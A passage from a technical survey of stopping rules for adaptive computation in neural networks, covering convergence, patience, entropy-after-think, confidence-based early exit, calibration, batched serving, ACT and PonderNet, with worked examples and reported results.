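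It's less clear that acceleration itself explains the result. For two updates of equal length $s$ with cosine $c$ between them, the acceleration is $s\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. When $c$ is between 0.5 and 0.65, this is 0.84 to 1.0 times $s$, so acceleration and step size would cross the same threshold at nearly the same time. But the second-order rule needs three updates before it can stop, while the step-size rule can stop after one. That delay may explain much of the second-order rule's safety at loose thresholds. A fairer comparison would require two consecutive values below the threshold for both rules.

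The second-order rule also has a blind spot of its own. A state that moves in a straight line at constant speed has zero acceleration:

| Movement of the state | Step size | Acceleration | Has it settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps shrink towards zero | falls to zero | falls to zero | yes |
| Equal steps around a circle | constant | constant | no |
| Equal steps in a straight line | constant | zero | no |

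In the last case, the second-order rule would stop the loop while the state was still moving without slowing down. Pappone and colleagues did not observe such straight movement, but they studied only one small model and averaged over tokens. They also suggest dividing the acceleration by the summed lengths of the two updates, so that one threshold works for loops of different scales. At the average angles they measured, that ratio would stay above 0.4 however short the updates became, so a threshold below 0.4 would never end the loop.

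### Counting layers that agree

Patience rules count consecutive results that agree. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attached a classifier to each layer of ALBERT, a 12-layer language model that shares its weights between layers. A counter starts at zero, goes up by one whenever a layer's top label matches the previous layer's, and returns to zero when it doesn't. The computation stops when the counter reaches a chosen number, called the patience. With a patience of 2, the labels horse, cow, cow, cow give counts of 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the network stops after the fourth layer and returns "cow".

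For networks that predict a number, the counter goes up if the prediction has moved by less than a set tolerance. (The printed formula omits the absolute value. Anyone who copies it literally will count every fall in the prediction, however large, as no change.)

With a patience of 6, ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on the GLUE development data rose from 84.4 to 85.1. The speed-up could not have been much larger, because a patience of 6 rules out stopping before the seventh of the 12 layers. Accuracy improved because the last layers made some predictions worse. On one of the tasks, the error rate rose after layer 10 even though the entropy of the predictions kept falling, so a rule based on low entropy would have rated the worse predictions as better. Accuracy did not improve in the same way for BERT, a similar model without shared weights, and on one large task it fell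 from 84.5% to 83.6%.

Accuracy was highest with a patience of 6 or 7. At lower settings, the layers' predictions sometimes match by chance before they have settled. A higher setting gives a late layer more opportunity to interrupt a run of correct predictions, and more inputs reach the final classifier.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that patience can improve accuracy under certain conditions. One of their examples has 12 classifiers for a two-way choice, each wrong 20% of the time, and a final classifier that is wrong 10% of the time. With a patience of 4, the network stops once five classifiers in a row give the same label. The chance that five given classifiers are all wrong is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. Adding up this chance over the possible starting positions shows that the network stops on a wrong label for at most about 0.2% of inputs. The first five classifiers agree on 33% of inputs,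 so at least that many stop early, and no more than about 0.6% of the early answers are wrong.

This is far better than 10%, but the calculation assumes that the layers make mistakes independently, and neighbouring layers work on nearly the same hidden state. If all the layers failed on the same inputs, five matching labels would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single label. In the researchers' simulation with independent errors, accuracy was highest at a patience of about 3, compared with 6 or 7 in the real network. They attribute the difference to the lower accuracy of early layers, but shared mistakes would have the same effect.

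Patience works with continuous measures too. *F-PABEE* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) counts consecutive layers whose probability distributions are similar, so the user can adjust the similarity threshold as well as the patience. *Thinking in Latents* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) places a few extra vectors before the question and refines them by running the language model repeatedly. It stops when the direction of the vectors' average has barely changed for several passes. On three sets of school mathematics problems, this used 48–60% fewer passes than always running eight. Accuracy was equal or better every time. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, rose from 14.0% to 17.2% on GSM8K with an average of 3.5 passes. The researchers did not test a fixed three or four passes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting the number of passes to each problem.

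### Entropy after each line of reasoning

A written chain of reasoning has no fixed-length state that sums it up, so Wang and colleagues track a single number computed from the text. Their method, Entropy After Think (EAT), uses the marker that a reasoning model writes when it finishes thinking and begins its answer. The algorithm starts with a mean $M_0 = 0$ and a variance $V_0 = 0$, and then repeats these steps:

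1. Let the model write the next line of reasoning, up to a blank line.
2. On a copy of the text so far, append the end-of-thinking marker and compute the probabilities of the next token. Call their entropy $E_n$.
3. Update the moving mean: $M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1} + \alpha E_n$.
4. Update the moving variance, using the new mean: $V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1} + \alpha(E_n - M_n)^2$.
5. Correct the variance for its start at zero: $V'_n = V_n / \big(1-(1-\alpha)^n\big)$.
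6. If $V'_n$ is below the threshold $\delta$, stop the reasoning and have the model answer. Do the same if the model has written the marker itself or reached the token limit. Otherwise return to step 1.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly old readings lose weight in the average. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the average covers roughly the last five lines. Wang and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked well, while 0.01 averaged over so many lines that the rule stopped late.

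Each check takes about as much computation as writing one more token, because the model has already processed the reasoning. Generating a complete provisional answer takes more than 50 times as long. For some older models, the signal is useful only when a phrase such as "The final answer:" follows the marker. Entropy measured at the end of a line without the marker was much noisier and did not clearly track accuracy.

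The researchers tested three open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they generated one long chain of reasoning and sampled up to 128 answers after each line to measure accuracy. They then worked out where each threshold would have stopped the reasoning. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12–22% fewer tokens than a static budget at the same accuracy. A rule based on the confidence of a five-token provisional answer did about as well as EAT on MATH-500, but each check took five times as much computation.

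The rule needs only the text of the reasoning, so a different and much smaller model can compute the entropy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters successfully stopped one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues also ran a 4-billion-parameter model on their own computer to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose provider released its full reasoning text but not its token probabilities. They tested only the first eight AIME 2025 problems because each cost $20–30. The rule stopped Claude on all but one of the problems it could solve, saving at least a minute each time. The entropy computed this way indicates when the small model's prediction has settled, but the large model's may settle at a different time.

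The entropy of a single token also may not reflect disagreement that appears later in the answer. The entropy of a whole answer is the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of each later token given those before it. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and is equally likely to answer 17 or 19. The first digit is always 1, so EAT is zero, although the entropy of the whole answer is 0.69. Wang and colleagues expect EAT to be a weaker signal for long outputs such as code. They cannot fully explain why it tracks accuracy as well as it does.

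### A constant entropy

The settings of the Claude test, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, reveal something that the word "variance" hides. Suppose the entropy has the same value $c$ after every line, so that its true variance is zero. The moving mean starts at zero and approaches $c$ only gradually. After $n$ lines it is $c(1 - 0.8^n)$, which is too low by $c \times 0.8^n$. The algorithm counts this gap as fluctuation. Adding up the squared gaps with their weights gives

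$$V_n = c^2 \times 0.8^{\,n+1}\,(1 - 0.8^n)$$

and the correction in step 5 removes the last factor:

$$V'_n = c^2 \times 0.8^{\,n+1}$$

The correction repairs the variance's start at zero but not the mean's. As a result, the number of lines before the rule stops depends on the level of the entropy, even when nothing moves:

| Constant entropy | Lines before the rule stops |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 |
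| 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 16 |
| 0.69 | 27 |
| 1.00 | 30 |
| 2.00 | 37 |

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. A model that stayed evenly split between two answers from the first line would therefore stop after 27 lines. A first reading below about 0.04 stops the reasoning after one line, before there is another reading to compare it with.

The rule can even stop later when the model becomes confident than when it stays uncertain, the reverse of what a user would want. Suppose the entropy is 1.0 for ten lines, then drops to 0.05 and stays there, as it might when the model finds the answer. The drop raises the moving variance, which takes a long time to fall again, so the rule stops only after line 39. If the entropy had stayed at 1.0, the rule would have stopped after line 30.

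Real readings are never constant. If they fluctuate independently around a fixed level, the corrected variance eventually averages 71% of the true variance, so a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a typical fluctuation of just under 0.04. On hard questions the entropy usually stays high and fluctuates by much more than this, which keeps the rule from stopping on them.

Starting the mean at the first reading would remove the dependence on the entropy's level, but the variance after one line would then always be zero, and every question would stop there unless the user also set a minimum number of lines. Starting at zero acts as a waiting period that is longer when the entropy is high. This may well help, because low entropy often accompanies a correct answer. But it also makes EAT partly a confidence rule, so its savings don't show that variance over time would work on its own.

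### Settled but wrong

*Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that neither stability nor confidence guarantees a correct prediction, and recommends measuring accuracy separately.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, EAT saved tokens when Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time by the end of its reasoning. On the full set, it had no advantage over a fixed token limit. A user can't apply that filter, because it requires the answer key. The model never solved some of the removed questions, and on those the entropy did not settle and the rule used the whole token budget. On others, accuracy started fairly high and declined as the reasoning went on, and the entropy either failed to settle or settled after the best stopping point.

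*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) tests more directly whether a network has finished computing once its hidden state stops changing. The network is a modified version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that can make several passes before producing each token. Aviss measured the distance between successive hidden states at 1,536 token positions over eight passes. By the second pass, the distance was close to zero at nearly all positions, whether the question needed one, two or four passes. The size of the distance also didn't predict whether the next pass would improve the result or make it worse.

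The distance adds up the changes in all 5,376 numbers of the state and ignores their direction. A small movement in a direction that affects the output can therefore change the answer, while a larger one in another direction may leave it unchanged. At tokens where a further pass sharply reorganised the state and changed the model's first choice, that pass typically replaced about half of the 100 most likely candidates. Near-ties explain few of the changes in first choice, since only 11.6% of the switches between runs of different depth involved two tokens with equal probability.

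More passes made the model less accurate overall. When every token received the same number of passes, the results on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond were:

| Passes per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 47.0% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 42.9% |

The model answered 109 questions correctly with one pass, but got 36 of them wrong with four. Four passes corrected only 12 of the 89 questions it got wrong with one. Even with a perfect threshold, a rule based on distance can't help here, because it needs two states to compute a distance. It can't stop before the second pass, and by then accuracy is already eight points lower.

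These results don't rule out every convergence rule, because Aviss trained the network with the equivalent of a single pass and added the other passes only in use. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* warns about similar fixed-depth training. Networks trained to make the loop converge do better. In Mathur and colleagues' experiments with a fixed tolerance, further refinement corrected 5.9% of predictions but turned 1.5% from right to wrong.

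A changing output is also an unreliable sign that the network needs more time. On 53 of the 198 questions, Aviss's network wrote a different text at each of the four depths but reached the correct answer every time, so the first pass was enough for these questions.

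## Stopping at an intermediate layer when confidence is high

A confidence rule can end the computation at the first classifier an input reaches, whereas a rule that checks whether the output has stopped changing needs at least two results to compare. Stopping on confidence works only if confident early answers are usually right.

### Adding classifiers to a network

The classifiers at the intermediate layers of an early-exit network can be very simple. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) shrink a layer's output by merging neighbouring values, then apply a single layer of weights. They place six of these classifiers at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation.

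A developer can add the classifiers to a finished network and train only them, keeping all the original weights frozen. This is quick and leaves the final answer unchanged, but the early layers have learned only to prepare material for later ones, so their output may be hard to classify. The alternative is to train everything together. Each of the $N$ classifiers then has its own penalty $L_n$ for wrong answers, and training minimises a weighted sum:

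$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n$$

Joint training makes the early answers much more accurate. Kaya and colleagues limited a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, to half its usual computation on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 66.5% when the classifiers were added after the network was trained, and 74.7% with joint training. The original network reached 75.1% when run in full.

### One picture through four exits

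*Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, by Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, illustrates early exit with a tiger in the snow. The top labels at the four exits are fox (58%), fox (53%), tiger (71%) and tiger (79%). Suppose dog is the only other class and the remaining probability is divided as in this table. The margin is the top probability minus the second-highest.

| Exit | Operations so far | Fox | Tiger | Dog | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
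|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 14 million | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 26 million | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 38 million | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the network stops at exit 3 and returns "tiger", which saves 32% of the computation. A margin threshold of 0.4 or an entropy threshold of 0.8 gives the same result. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.55 makes the network stop at exit 1 and return "fox". If no exit passes the test, the network returns the last exit's prediction.

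The signals can conflict. From exit 1 to exit 2, confidence and margin fall, which suggests more doubt. Entropy also falls, because the probability of "dog" is now close to zero, and this suggests less doubt. An entropy threshold of 0.9 would stop the computation at exit 2 and return "fox", even though confidence and margin are at their lowest there. A patience rule with a patience of 1 would do the same, because exits 1 and 2 both predict "fox".

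### The first designs

Teerapittayanon and colleagues trained their side branches jointly with the main network and used entropy thresholds. They tested three networks, the first on handwritten digits and the other two on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Share leaving at each exit | Accuracy without exits | Accuracy with exits | Speed-up on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 94.3%, 5.6% | 99.20% | 99.25% | 4.7× |
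| AlexNet | 65.6%, 25.2%, 9.2% | 78.38% | 79.19% | 2.4× |
| ResNet-110 | 41.5%, 13.8%, 44.7% | 80.70% | 79.17% | 1.9× |

The largest speed-up, LeNet's, is weak evidence for the stopping rule, because LeNet's side branch was almost as accurate as the full network. A smaller network would have been nearly as good for every digit. The thresholds also differed widely, so one that works for one network can't be assumed to work for another. The first threshold was 0.0001 for AlexNet, which requires a top probability above 99.999%, and 0.3 for ResNet.

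Adding exits can also make a network's final classifier less accurate. When Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet with one intermediate classifier, the final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%. They suggest that the early layers adapt to the nearby classifier and discard information that later layers need. Early layers are also poorly suited to classification because they detect fine details such as edges, while recognising an object requires a coarser view of the whole image.

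Their network, MSDNet, addresses both problems. It keeps fine and coarse versions of the picture from the first layer on, and it connects each layer to all later ones, so later layers can recover what an intermediate layer discarded. On ImageNet, it reached about 75% accuracy with 1.7 billion operations per picture, around 6 points more than a ResNet using the same computation. On CIFAR-100, it used a tenth of the computation of a 110-layer ResNet to reach the same accuracy.

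Huang and colleagues derive the thresholds from a computation budget. They assume that a fixed fraction $q$ of the pictures reaching any exit will leave there, so the share leaving at exit $k$ is

$$q_k = z\,(1-q)^{k-1}q$$

where $z$ makes the shares add up to one. With $q = 0.5$ and the costs in the tiger example, the shares are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, and the average cost is 13.5 million operations. They choose the $q$ that fits the budget, then set each threshold so that about the right share of held-out pictures leaves at each exit. This controls the amount of computation but not the accuracy.

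### Inputs that later layers spoil

Kaya and colleagues used their classifiers to look for pictures that an early layer gets right and the last layer gets wrong, which they call "overthinking". They added six classifiers to a trained VGG-16 network that labelled 59% of the pictures in Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) correctly. At least one of the seven classifiers, counting the network's original output layer, was right on 75% of the pictures. On 16% of the pictures, then, an earlier classifier was right and the last one was wrong. Across their networks and datasets, such cases made up as much as half of all errors.

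No stopping rule could reach 75%, because choosing the right classifier every time requires knowing the correct answer, and one of seven different guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Confidence is little help in finding the correct early answers that later layers replaced with wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so a threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many wrong answers.

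Early exit nevertheless improved accuracy in some of Kaya and colleagues' tests, though joint training explains much of the gain. On Tiny ImageNet, a jointly trained VGG-16 with early exits reached 63.4%, compared with 58.6% for the original network, but its sixth classifier reached 63.1% without any stopping rule. When they added the classifiers to an already trained network, the sixth scored 59.3% and the best stopping rule scored 60.4%. Stopping therefore added about one point at most.

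Stopping early made a much larger difference when they deliberately corrupted the later layers. They trained a VGG-16 to classify any picture with a small white square in one corner as a dog. On these pictures, the fourth classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the last 12%. Stopping early with a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy from 12% to 84%. An attacker who knew about the early exits could presumably train the trigger into the earlier layers too.

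### Exits inside a language model

A language model can stop at a different layer for each token. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) trained all eight output layers of Google's T5 model to predict the next token. The most effective rule it tested stops at the first layer where the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens exceeds a threshold.

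Skipping layers creates a problem for later tokens. When layer 6 processes a token, it uses attention to combine that token's state with the layer-5 states of all earlier tokens. A token that exited at layer 2 has no layer-5 state, so Schuster and colleagues copy its layer-2 state to all the layers it skipped. Each of these layers then applies its own weights to the copy to compute the token's "keys" and "values", which determine how much attention the token gets and what it contributes.

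To test the copying separately from the stopping rule, they used an idealised rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On news summaries, this rule used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the exit layer's finished keys and values instead of its state, the score fell to 23.02. The upper layers can evidently use an early state, but only if they compute keys and values from it with their own weights.

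A real rule sometimes picks a wrong token, and every later token then builds on it. Mistakes near the start therefore do the most damage, so Schuster and colleagues use a stricter threshold there. For token $t$ of at most $N$, it is

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.72 at the end. A statistical procedure sets $\lambda$ to limit the loss of quality. With an allowed loss of 2 ROUGE-L points, the model used 3.75 layers per token and ran an estimated 1.96 times as fast. With 5 points, it used 1.73 layers and ran 3.53 times as fast. However, the output layers performed about twice as many arithmetic operations as before, because each check computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The model was faster only because the chip can run these checks in parallel with the next layer.

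### Why confidence can be high on a wrong answer

Softmax compares the classes only with each other, and no output stands for "none of these". The probabilities depend on the gaps between the scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same number above 1 raises confidence without changing the label. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 66.5%. Doubling the scores raises this to 86.7%, and tripling them raises it to 95.0%.

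Training rewards large scores because the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the top class in this example is correct, the penalty falls from 0.41 to 0.14 and then to 0.05 as the scores grow, even though the network already had the right label. A network that fits its training pictures well can therefore keep lowering the penalty by enlarging its weights. These larger weights also produce large scores for new pictures, including those the network gets wrong.

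Overconfidence at an exit makes the network stop too early. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, added a classifier to every layer of a vision transformer, another type of image network. When they showed it a photograph of a snake with no distracting objects and used a threshold of 0.75, the network stopped at layer 5 with a wrong label. In a large MSDNet, they found that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew with depth, so later layers can be overconfident too.

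### A Bayesian remedy

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, but other values might fit the training data almost as well. Meronen and colleagues account for this in the last layer of each exit by replacing its fixed weights with a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is narrow for weights where a small change would greatly increase the training penalty and wide where it would make little difference. It approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each set of weights given the training data.

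The class scores now have a distribution too, and it is wider for unfamiliar inputs. The method draws 50 sets of scores, applies softmax to each and averages the results. Suppose there are two classes and the trained weights put the first ahead by 3 points, which gives it a probability of 95.3%. If leads of 0, 3 and 6 are equally plausible, the probabilities are 50%, 95.3% and 99.8%, and the average is 81.7%. Confidence falls because the smaller lead lowers the probability much more than the larger lead raises it. With a threshold of 0.9, the network would continue instead of stopping.

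The second part of the remedy pools the predictions of all the exits reached so far, weighting each by its computation:

$$p^{\text{pooled}}_k = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

If the probabilities in the tiger example were the separate outputs of the exits, the pooled probability of "tiger" at exit 3 would be (7 × 0.30 + 14 × 0.41 + 26 × 0.71) / 47 = 0.56, not 0.71. The probability that earlier exits gave to "fox" lowers the pooled value, so a network with a threshold of 0.7 would continue past exit 3. Pooling needs almost no extra computation.

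Meronen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on MSDNet. The results below are for the largest version, with accuracy averaged over a range of computation budgets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | Standard | Posterior only | Pooling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.36% | 75.32% | 76.32% | 76.34% |
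| CIFAR-100, calibration error | 0.178 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 74.33% | 74.29% | 74.82% | 74.80% |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.032 |

The posterior made confidence more realistic, but pooling produced all of the improvement in accuracy. Using both helps less when a network is not overconfident to begin with. For the smallest ImageNet network, the combination raised calibration error from 0.019 to 0.052.

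Pooling could raise accuracy by improving the answers or by improving the decisions about when to stop. To separate the two, Meronen and colleagues kept the standard network's answers on CIFAR-100 and used the improved confidence only to decide when to stop. Accuracy rose, and it rose further when they also used the improved answers. Pooling changes which pictures rank as most certain, so better calibration may not be the reason the stopping decisions improved.

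### Thresholds on measured accuracy

Mofakhami and colleagues measure how accurate the network is at each confidence level, without changing the confidence itself. Their method, Performance Control Early Exiting, first runs held-out pictures with known labels through the whole network. For each layer, it sorts the pictures into 50 bins by confidence and records the accuracy in each bin. When a new picture reaches a layer, the method looks up the accuracy for its confidence and stops if that accuracy is at least the user's target. For example, with a target of 73%, a picture with 0.90 confidence at layer 2 continues if held-out answers with that confidence were right only 70% of the time. If its confidence at layer 4 is 0.80, it can stop there if held-out answers with that confidence were right 76% of the time.

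The user sets a single target for all layers instead of a separate confidence threshold for each. Mofakhami and colleagues compared the method with a plain confidence threshold on a large, eight-layer MSDNet and CIFAR-100. With both thresholds at 0.73, their method reached 73.97% accuracy with 3.02 layers on average, while the confidence rule reached 72.72%, just below the target, with 2.43 layers. The extra accuracy thus took about 24% more layers, and a stricter confidence threshold might have bought much the same. The advantage of the method is that the user can choose the accuracy in advance. (The researchers also report better results than the Laplace method, but they drew only one set of scores for it and left its settings at their defaults.)

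The recorded accuracies may be too high for the pictures that reach a layer. They are computed from all held-out pictures, but in use the easier ones have already left at earlier layers. Suppose layer 3 labels 100 held-out pictures with 0.9 confidence, and 90 of the labels are right. If 80 of those pictures would have left earlier, and layer 3 labels 78 of the 80 correctly, then it labels only 12 of the remaining 20 correctly, or 60%. Recording accuracy only for the pictures that reach each layer would correct this.

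In the same experiments, a large network with early exits was more accurate than a small one run in full, and used no more computation. The large network's accuracy was 73.06% on CIFAR-100 and 72.13% on ImageNet, compared with 71.24% and 70.7% for the small one.

### How much current language models can skip

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers recent models could skip with an idealised rule. It compares the token scores at each layer with those of the last layer, which a real rule can't see, and stops when they are similar enough. The researchers chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy to about 5 points:

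| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

This is far less than the idealised rule of Schuster and colleagues, which skipped about 80% of T5's output layers. One reason is that nobody had trained these models to make predictions at intermediate layers, so such training might still allow larger savings. Another is that longer training seems to move decisions towards the last layers. In Pythia, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, the middle layers came to resemble the final one less as training went on. Wei and colleagues found more potential for early exit in larger models, particularly those with more than 20 billion parameters.

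### One slow request in a batch

Skipping layers doesn't always save time on a server. Teerapittayanon and colleagues noted that larger batches reduce the benefit of early exit, because every input in a batch has to finish before the next batch starts. Language models have the same problem at every token. Servers process many requests together because reading the model's weights from memory takes most of the time, and one read serves the whole batch. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a step on Llama-2-70B took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47.

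If even one token in the batch continues, the server has to read the weights of the deeper layers. When each token has a 90% chance of leaving early, all the tokens in a batch of 16 leave early together in $0.9^{16}$ = 19% of steps. For a batch of 47, this happens in 0.7% of steps.

Making the whole batch follow one decision doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues tested group decisions on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained for early exit, using BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The full model scored 46.8%, and early exit with each request processed alone scored 43.0%. When the batch exited early only by unanimous decision, accuracy was 46.2%, but just 0.1% of tokens exited early. When a majority was enough, accuracy fell to 13.2%, because the vote made many tokens exit early despite low confidence.

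DREX makes tokens that need the deeper layers wait at the exit, then runs those layers for all of them together once every few steps. Meanwhile, a waiting request can continue from the exit layer's guess, which the next deep pass checks. In a test with artificial exits, 90% of tokens exited after a quarter of the layers and 40% of the guesses were right. DREX ran Llama-2-70B 2.2 times as fast as the full model, compared with a theoretical 3.1 times for a single request. But the waiting makes the output less smooth, and the longest pauses between tokens grew to as much as 2.64 times those of the full model.

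A related method lets each token skip layers in the middle of the network. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3-8B that skips 8 of its 32 layers on average. In a standard program, this version generated text 14.6–21.0% more slowly than the original. With a serving system built for skipping, its average response time on GSM8K was 36.8% shorter than the original's when the server was close to capacity, mostly because of shorter queues, but only 6.6% shorter at a lighter load. When requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, it completed 11.3% more requests per second.

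These systems preserve the accuracy of the early-exit or layer-skipping model, but they can't recover accuracy that model has already lost. The layer-skipping Llama scored 8.4 points below the original on BBH. The models that Liu and colleagues tested lost almost nothing on news summaries but up to 33 points on GSM8K. On the news summaries, DREX ran 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as the full model.

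## Training a network to decide when to stop

The rules so far use numbers that a network already produces, such as its confidence or the change in its state. In learned halting, developers train part of the network to decide when to stop. It is hard to find a training target for this part because data sets contain correct answers but not correct stopping times.

### Adaptive computation time

Graves designed adaptive computation time (ACT) for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. ACT lets the network take several steps on each item. After step $n$, an extra output turns the network's state $s_n$ into a halting value between 0 and 1:

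$$h_n = \sigma(w \cdot s_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The program adds up the halting values and ends the computation at step $N$, the first at which the total reaches 0.99. (A limit of exactly 1 would always require at least two steps, because a single halting value never quite reaches 1.) It then averages the outputs of all the steps. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets the remainder $R$, so that the weights add up to one:

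$$R = 1-\sum_{n<N} h_n, \qquad y = \sum_{n<N} h_n\,y_n + R\,y_N$$

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, 0.7 and then 1.1, so the network stops at step 3 and gives the steps weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the steps output 2, 4 and 9, the network returns their weighted average, 4.9, which no single step produced. Averaging lets training adjust the halting values smoothly, without the noise that random stopping would add. Graves expected the weight to concentrate on a single step as training converges, in which case the averaging would no longer matter.

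### The price of a step

Without a penalty, the network tends to compute for as long as it can. ACT therefore adds a time cost to the usual prediction loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \tau\,(N + R)$$

In the example, $N + R$ is 3.3. Small changes in the halting values usually leave $N$ unchanged, so training can't reduce $N$ directly. Instead, training reduces $R$ by raising the halting values before the last step. Once the first two values add up to 0.99, the network stops after two steps instead of three.

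Raising $h_n$ shifts weight from the last output to output $n$ and lowers the time penalty at a rate of $\tau$. Training therefore raises $h_n$ unless the shift increases the prediction loss at a rate of $\tau$ or more. In effect, $\tau$ is the extra loss that the developer will accept to save time. Loss and time have no common unit, so $\tau$ is hard to choose in advance.

Graves trained 20 networks at each of many values of the time penalty $\tau$. In one task, the networks had to determine whether a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, contained an odd number of ones. Networks without ACT were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with ACT and $\tau$ at 0.03 or below had a mean error under 5%. When the penalty was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps on easy and hard lists, and their errors rose sharply with difficulty.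 On a task with chains of logical operations, networks with a high penalty took only one step, as if they had no ACT. When the penalty was very low, the number of steps varied widely.

The form of the penalty matters too. Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as a chance of stopping, but the networks learned to keep this number low while still taking many steps. Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The total stays below 0.99 until step 10, so the network takes ten steps, but the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The last output gets a weight of just 0.02, but the networks learned to make it very large, which let it dominate the average.

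ACT barely improved predictions on Wikipedia text, but it had a useful property that entropy lacks: it could avoid extra steps where they wouldn't help. In a passage containing random ID numbers, the network took no extra steps on the digits, although their entropy was high. More computation can't make random digits predictable, so extra steps would have taken time without reducing the loss.

### A distribution over stopping times

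Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, give the halting value a different meaning. They treat it as a conditional probability $\lambda_n$, the chance of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

For the same three halting values, the two methods give:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later steps |
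|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting value | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Weight in ACT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stopping probability in PonderNet | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.252 |

ACT always stops at step 3. At inference, PonderNet makes a random draw at every step to decide whether to stop, and returns the output of the step where it stops. The probability that it has stopped by step 3 is 0.748, so it continues past that step about one time in four.

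During training, PonderNet computes the loss at every step up to a limit and averages the losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\,L(y,\hat y_n) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G\big)$$

ACT averages the outputs of its steps, while PonderNet averages their losses. Suppose the correct output is 1, and two equally weighted steps output 0 and 2. ACT's average output is 1, so its error is zero even though both steps are wrong. With squared error, PonderNet's loss is 1. PonderNet therefore trains each likely stopping point to be right by itself, which an early-exit network needs.

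The second term replaces ACT's time penalty. It pulls the stopping probabilities towards a prior $p_G$, a geometric distribution in which the chance of stopping is $\lambda_p$ at every step. The average under this prior is $1/\lambda_p$ steps, so a developer who expects about five steps sets $\lambda_p$ to 0.2. The prior also gives every step some probability, so training continues to explore different stopping times. The pull is weak. If a fourth step takes the remaining probability of 0.252 in the example, and the prior is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), the divergence is 0.105. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Banino and colleagues used, this adds only 0.001 to the loss.

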